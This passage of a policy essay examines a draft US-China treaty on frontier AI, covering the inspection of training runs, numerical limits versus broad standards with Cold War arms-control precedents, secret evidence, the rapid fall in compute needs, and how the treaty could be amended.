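On the other hand, countries normally keep any freedom they have not given up by treaty, and a rival can abuse a rule that settles doubtful cases against them. The draft does not require an inspector to give reasons for refusing a run, so China could delay an American company's model for commercial advantage, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese company. The list of approved techniques could also exclude a new method that makes models safer.

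For large training runs, the presumption of coverage is still the better choice, because a few weeks' delay does much less harm than a dangerous model that nobody can recall. The presumption is harder to justify near the monitoring threshold, where a run takes sixteen chips about a week. For runs that small, a refusal could lapse after a fixed period unless the inspector gave reasons that the technical body accepted. That would give the technical body something like a casting vote, which both countries may be unwilling to concede.

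### Numbers or judgement

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into "concrete, checkable claims". The Krasnoyarsk dispute shows why that is worth doing. A photograph could show whether a radar stood on the border and faced outwards, but not whether its owner would use it to track satellites.

A numerical limit does not prevent every dispute, however. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for such limits, the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In December 1985 the White House called several Soviet tests a "likely violation" of that cap, but acknowledged that verification was uncertain. Many seismologists thought the American estimates of the explosions were too high. Both governments knew what 150 kilotons meant but disagreed about whether a test had exceeded it.

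Broad standards can cover things nobody foresaw. The draft restricts research that would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence, and it is hard to see what number could replace those words. But a standard needs somebody who can apply it. The Standing Consultative Commission could not settle what "rapid" meant because neither government had to accept the other's answer. Under the draft, a research division would answer researchers' questions about which research is restricted. This should work for routine cases, though a veto could still block a decision on a contested one.

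Secret evidence would remain a problem under either kind of rule. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes one scheme in which a data centre verified by both countries runs computations without exposing private data. If it worked, a company could prove something about a training run without handing its code to a rival. The scheme would be less useful against a hidden data centre, where the evidence would probably come from spies or satellites, as it did in 1985.

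### Quick changes or a stable text

AI may change too fast for ordinary treaty negotiations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. The missile-defence talks lasted almost four years. At that rate, a model that needed 10^24 FLOP when such talks began would need about 1.2 × 10^22 when they ended (10^24 ÷ 3^4). The draft's research ban is meant to slow this trend, but if some research continued despite the ban, a ceiling that took four years to change would be almost useless. An emergency power that expires after thirty days is a reasonable answer.

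The case for a stable text is that countries need to know what they are agreeing to. Under START I, the commission could change technical procedures without a formal amendment, but not the parties' substantive rights or obligations. By that standard, the Director-General could revise the method for counting FLOP but not the ceiling. A sudden cut to a threshold could also disrupt work already under way, and the draft's article on training has no rule for runs that inspectors approved before the cut.

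A more serious objection is that the Council could permanently amend the agreement by consensus, without giving the other members a vote. If the United States and China banned a kind of training that a third country relied on, that country could leave only by giving twelve months' notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters.
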